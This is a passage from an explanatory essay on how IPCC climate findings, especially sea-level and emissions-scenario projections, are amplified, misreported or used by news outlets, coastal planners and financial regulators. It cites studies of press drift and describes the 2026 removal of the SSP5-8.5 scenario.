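If readers who saw only the range gave much lower estimates than the other groups, and lower estimates than the experts, that would directly support the critics' claim about omission. If all four groups gave similar answers, adding a sentence to the summary would do little for public understanding. If people who saw the 2-metre sentence without a probability thought such a rise was about as likely as not, the IPCC would have a reason to print a rough probability, even if it could defend that number only as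 an upper limit.

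## How findings reach newspapers, planners and financial institutions

Most people encounter IPCC findings indirectly, through news stories, sea walls that engineers designed around a projection, or pension funds that managers tested against a climate scenario. In each case someone chooses which numbers to pass on, often in a hurry. Journalists may have as little as 24 hours to digest a report before it becomes public, according to USC's *AI bridges the gap between data and dialogue for climate journalism*.

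### What happens to a claim on its way to the press

Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, followed claims from the scientists' Technical Summary to the Summary for Policymakers, and from there to the press. They matched about 114,000 pairs of claims from all six Assessment Reports and ten major US and UK news outlets, and used language models to assess how the later version of each claim differed from the earlier one.

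In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, Pielke writes that three models (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) rated each pair of texts from −2 to +2. A positive score meant that the later text stressed the severe end of the range in its source. For example, AR6 projects a sea-level rise of 0.28 to 1.01 metres by 2100 across all its scenarios. An article that printed both figures should score about zero, and one that printed only "up to 1.01 metres" should score higher. The models also checked whether the later text had dropped terms such as "very likely" or singled out the results of one emissions scenario.

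On average, claims moved towards the severe end at both steps. The paper gives the average shift as a percentage of the largest possible upward shift, 2 points, so 13% is about a quarter of a point. The last column of the table shows how many more claims in every 100 moved up than down, assuming every shift was by a single point.

| Step | Share of the maximum shift | Points on the scale | Net upward shifts per 100 claims |
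|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Summary to Summary for Policymakers | 4–13%, depending on the report | 0.08–0.26 | 8–26 |
| Summary for Policymakers to the press | 5–9% | 0.10–0.18 | 10–18 |

The drift is modest, and most claims may not have changed even in AR4, where it was largest. But between the two summaries, the drift was in the same direction in all six reports, and it was stronger in the last three than in the first three. The loss of uncertainty terms contributed a little to it, and the choice of scenario contributed almost nothing. The figures that writers emphasized stayed within the ranges the IPCC accepts.

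The scores from all three models pointed in the same direction, although Gemini's were lower than the other two models'. The result also held after each of five changes to the sample, such as removing the Guardian, which amplified claims most, or the Wall Street Journal, which toned them down most. Fox News stayed closest to the source. Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets covered AR6 almost identically, although their coverage of the three previous reports had differed.

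The three models could agree and still share a mistake, because language models learn from much the same text. Pielke welcomes the result but has a different objection. A range such as 0.28 to 1.01 metres runs across scenarios, and its top comes from the highest one, SSP5-8.5. A writer who stresses 1.01 metres is therefore also stressing that scenario, but the method counts this as severity, not as a choice of scenario. His objection seems right, so the paper probably understates how much the highest scenario contributes.

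The Spectator Australia soon misreported the paper too, calling it "independent peer-reviewed research". It is a working paper, which economists circulate before peer review. Pielke called the findings preliminary.

*Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) compared 1.1 million pairs of findings and found that, in science news, journalists tended to tone down the certainty and strength of claims from papers' abstracts. They more often overstated findings from the limitations sections. If the same is true of climate reports, the press may present a low-confidence outcome as more certain than the report does.

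A much smaller study, by Painter, Marshall and Leitzell (2025), used human readers to examine how news outlets covered AR6's scenarios. According to Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, the sample was 252 articles from Britain, the United States, India, several African countries and Reuters, all published within two or three days of a Working Group report. Journalists mostly wrote of "projections" and "pathways", sometimes of "forecasts", and very rarely of doomsday. This is more consistent with a small average shift than with a press that routinely predicts catastrophe. However, one of the researchers had worked in Working Group I's support unit, and coverage in the first three days may be the most careful.

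### Stressing the top of the range and missing the tail

Pielke thinks the result "comprehensively refutes" the argument by Brysse and colleagues that climate scientists err on the side of least drama. It counts against one version of that argument, that authors and governments generally water down the numbers when they turn the Technical Summary into the Summary for Policymakers. If that were so, the scores should have been negative, but they were positive in all six reports.

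But Brysse and colleagues focused mainly on an earlier stage, when scientists decide what the evidence supports and what to leave out. They compared projections with later measurements. A summary can emphasise the top of a range even when the range itself is too low.

AR4 had the largest upward shift between its two summaries, but its sea-level table left out the faster ice flow that worried glaciologists most. Anyone who quoted the top of the table's range, 59 cm, and ignored the bottom, 18 cm, was emphasizing the high end of a range that excluded the added rise from faster ice flow.

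The scoring can't detect this kind of omission, because it averages only claims that appear in both texts. Suppose a Technical Summary gives a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres and adds that 2 metres cannot be ruled out. One summary says "up to 1.01 metres" and leaves out the 2 metres. Another gives the whole range and includes the 2 metres. The first gets a positive score and the second a score near zero, although only the second mentions a possible rise about twice as large. Critics who say the first summary exaggerates and critics who say it leaves out the most severe outcome can therefore both be right.

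Some of the dropped claims may have been reassuring, and if so, the summaries lean further towards severity than the scores suggest. Researchers could check this by listing every claim in the Technical Summary that is missing from the Summary for Policymakers and rating its severity. Janzwood found that low-certainty findings rarely reach the summaries, but he didn't sort them by severity.

### 2007: from 88 to 59 cm

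When AR4's summary came out in February 2007, many articles and blogs took the sea-level table as good news. Rahmstorf found some that reported a cut from 88 to 59 cm and others that reported a cut from 88 to 43 cm. The 88 and 59 cm figures were calculated differently, and on a comparable basis the upper estimate had hardly changed. Comparing 88 with 43 was a worse mistake, because 88 was the top of a range and 43 was the midpoint of the range for the highest scenario in an earlier draft.

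Some government delegates had anticipated this problem and asked at the approval meeting for a direct comparison of the old and new figures. The meeting decided against it because the details were too complicated. The authors told delegates that, on a comparable basis, the new models gave slightly higher central estimates than the old ones. The published summary included only two general statements that the results were similar. Rahmstorf later made the comparison in a few paragraphs of a blog post.

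Gattuso (2007), in *March of the Lemmings*, written for the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative US think tank, accused the media of shunning the good news on sea level. Rahmstorf thought they reported it too often, but neither writer counted articles. Gattuso's notes quote the IPCC's admission that it understood ice flow poorly, so Gattuso had seen the caveat and still accepted the conclusion.

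Even writers who thought the IPCC's sea-level projection was too low could treat it as an upper limit. Begley, in *Mistakes Revealed in IPCC Sea-Level Measurements*, called 26 to 59 cm the IPCC's "worst-case scenario" before explaining why it was an underestimate. In 2010 Legal Planet's *Why Doesn't Anyone Care When IPCC UNDER-Estimates Climate Impacts* made the plausible but hypothetical argument that the press would have treated the same errors as a scandal if they had raised the estimate.

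### 2026: the end of the highest scenario

In April 2026 climate modellers published a new set of scenarios without SSP5-8.5, partly because climate policy had made its emissions implausible. On 16 May President Trump wrote that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. The next day the New York Post reported that the IPCC had "quietly adjusted" its framework.

McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, corrected both claims for Carbon Brief. A group of modellers under the World Climate Research Programme, not the IPCC, designs the emissions scenarios, and the IPCC's comments on the draft were given no more weight than anyone else's. The change was not quiet either, since the modellers began in 2023 and put their proposal out for public review. Yandell (2026), in *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios*, describes the change as a regularly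 scheduled revision. On 20 May the IPCC said that several news reports had wrongly attributed the modellers' paper to it.

The liberal watchdog Media Matters also made this error. *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*, its collection of conservative coverage, refers to a decision by the IPCC.

Some outlets treated the change as the end of the worst case. ScienceAlert reported that scientists had ruled out the worst emissions scenario, though its headline added "We're Not Off The Hook" (Cockerill 2026, *Scientists Rule Out a Worst-Case Climate Scenario*). The Swedish magazine Fokus announced that UN researchers were scrapping the worst climate scenario (Bolling 2026, *FN-forskare skrotar värsta klimatscenariot*). *Avoiding 'worse-case' climate warming is big news. But is it true?* (Spratt 2026) lists similar headlines, including one in the Washington Post that told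 readers not to count on a climate apocalypse.

Others treated it as proof that earlier warnings were alarmist. Media Matters quotes a New York Post editorial that called past warnings "overblown from the start", and the Fox News host Greg Gutfeld, who said the UN had "rescinded all dire predictions". National Review's editors made a similar case but conceded that the modellers' explanation could count in favour of climate policy. The Blaze correctly reported the warming projections for the old scenarios, in an article that called such scenarios tools of "activist propaganda".

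The critics were partly right, since some researchers had treated RCP8.5 as a forecast. A May 2025 White House order had already cited federal agencies' use of the scenario as an example of misleading science. But even without that scenario, warming could reach 4.4°C by 2100. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler replied to the critics in *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*.

The new scenarios also leave out the low end of the earlier range. Chris Smith, one of the modellers, told Carbon Brief that the lowest path now peaks at about 1.7°C, so none of the scenarios keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout. Headlines could just as accurately have reported that the best case had been dropped.

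The IPCC had judged that SSP5-8.5 had a low likelihood, but it left this judgment out of the 2021 Summary for Policymakers, which made the confusion more likely. Journalists who worked from the summary had little reason to know of the judgment, so in 2026 they could mistake it for a new admission of error. The IPCC's statement of 20 May described the scenario as the most extreme of five and also didn't mention the earlier judgment.

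None of this coverage shows what the public believed. People choose their news partly to suit opinions they already hold, and a viewer who agreed with Gutfeld in May may already have agreed with him in April. To measure the effect of the headlines, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after, or randomly assign people to see different headlines.

### What coastal planners do with the range

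Planners have to write a figure into a rule, and some of them go well beyond the likely range when failure would be serious.

New Zealand's national guidance follows the IPCC most closely. Its highest planning scenario for sea-level rise uses the 83rd percentile of the better-supported projections under very high emissions, which is the top of the likely range. On that emissions path, there would still be about a one-in-six chance of a higher rise. The guidance addresses that risk by asking councils to use adaptive pathways.

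California's 2018 guidance recommended planning for more sea-level rise where flooding would do more harm. For San Francisco in 2100, under high emissions, a project that could tolerate flooding, such as a coastal path, could use about 1 metre, the top of the likely range. For housing, the guidance recommended about 2.1 metres, which the state's advisers estimated had a 1-in-200 chance of being exceeded. For critical infrastructure, planners were to consider 3.1 metres, a figure that had no probability attached and that the state later removed. The lower two figures relied much less on the disputed mechanism, so a council that had used them for ordinary buildings had less to revise.

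Britain's 2009 climate projections included a separate range for extreme sea level rise, called H++, of 0.93 to 1.9 metres by 2100. The range had no assigned probability, but its top was described as very unlikely this century. The engineers planning London's flood defences used H++ to check that they could switch to larger works if the sea began to rise that fast, instead of building for 1.9 metres at the outset.

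The H++ scenario appeared two years after AR4's 59 cm figure, which suggests that British planners did not treat that figure as an upper limit. However, these three governments have strong scientific agencies, and a poorer country or a small town may just copy the headline range. A strict standard also doesn't show that residents are worried, since most of them have probably never seen the sea-level figure used to design their sea wall.

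### What banks and pension funds do with it

Financial institutions need climate losses expressed in money, so they depend on economists' damage estimates as well as on climate projections. *Financial climate risk* (2024), a review of the field, lists the IPCC's terms "likelihood" and "confidence" among the major difficulties for these institutions.

Damage estimates can also mislead readers by sounding worse than they are. The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Highbrow climate misinformation*, cites a Globe and Mail article saying that climate change would cut the world economy by a third. Readers may take this to mean that people will be a third poorer than today, but the studies compare a warmer future with a future without climate change. If incomes would otherwise double, losing a third would still leave people a third richer than they are now.

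The most widely used financial scenarios come from the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors. In its scenario of unchanged policies, the world warms by about 3°C by 2100. The network acknowledges that its damage estimates leave out tipping points, so its "hot house" scenario does not include the damage from a collapse in part of the climate system.

In late 2024 the network sharply raised its projected losses, using a paper that Maximilian Kotz and colleagues had published in *Nature* that year. Kotz and his colleagues retracted it in December 2025, after other economists showed that faulty data for Uzbekistan had inflated its results. California's planners had a similar experience with a single striking study of ice cliffs. Both groups were trying to take severe losses seriously, but they relied on evidence that few others had yet tested.

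In the harshest scenario of the Bank of England's 2021 climate test of large banks and insurers, warming reached 3.3°C by 2050. The Bank did not expect this to happen. It moved damage from later decades forward so that it would fall within a 30-year exercise. Like a storyline, the scenario has no probability attached.

British law requires less of pension funds. Under regulations from 2021, trustees of large schemes must analyse at least two scenarios, one of which must assume warming of 1.5 to 2°C. Trustees choose the other, so they could comply without testing any scenario close to the unlikely but severe outcomes. *Planetary Solvency* calls for the financial sector to start its risk analysis with ruinous outcomes instead.

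Investors and governments that look only at the "likely" range may react perversely to a new report. In *Beliefs, evidence, and climate action*, Freeman, Groom and colleagues modelled how a policymaker would respond when the likely range for climate sensitivity changed from 1.5–4.5°C in AR5 to 2.5–4.0°C in AR6. A policymaker who took each range at face value would become less willing to act, because the narrower range leaves less chance of very high warming.

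A policymaker who combined the new evidence with earlier beliefs might draw the opposite conclusion. Suppose someone starts out expecting a sensitivity of 2°C, give or take 1°C, and treats each report as evidence centred on 3°C. AR5's wide range is weak evidence and moves the estimate only to about 2.3°C. AR6's range is half as wide, so it carries four times the weight and moves the same starting estimate to about 2.6°C. The narrower range that reassures one reader can therefore persuade a sceptic that the problem is worse. Freeman and colleagues derived this result from a model and did not observe how policymakers read the two reports.
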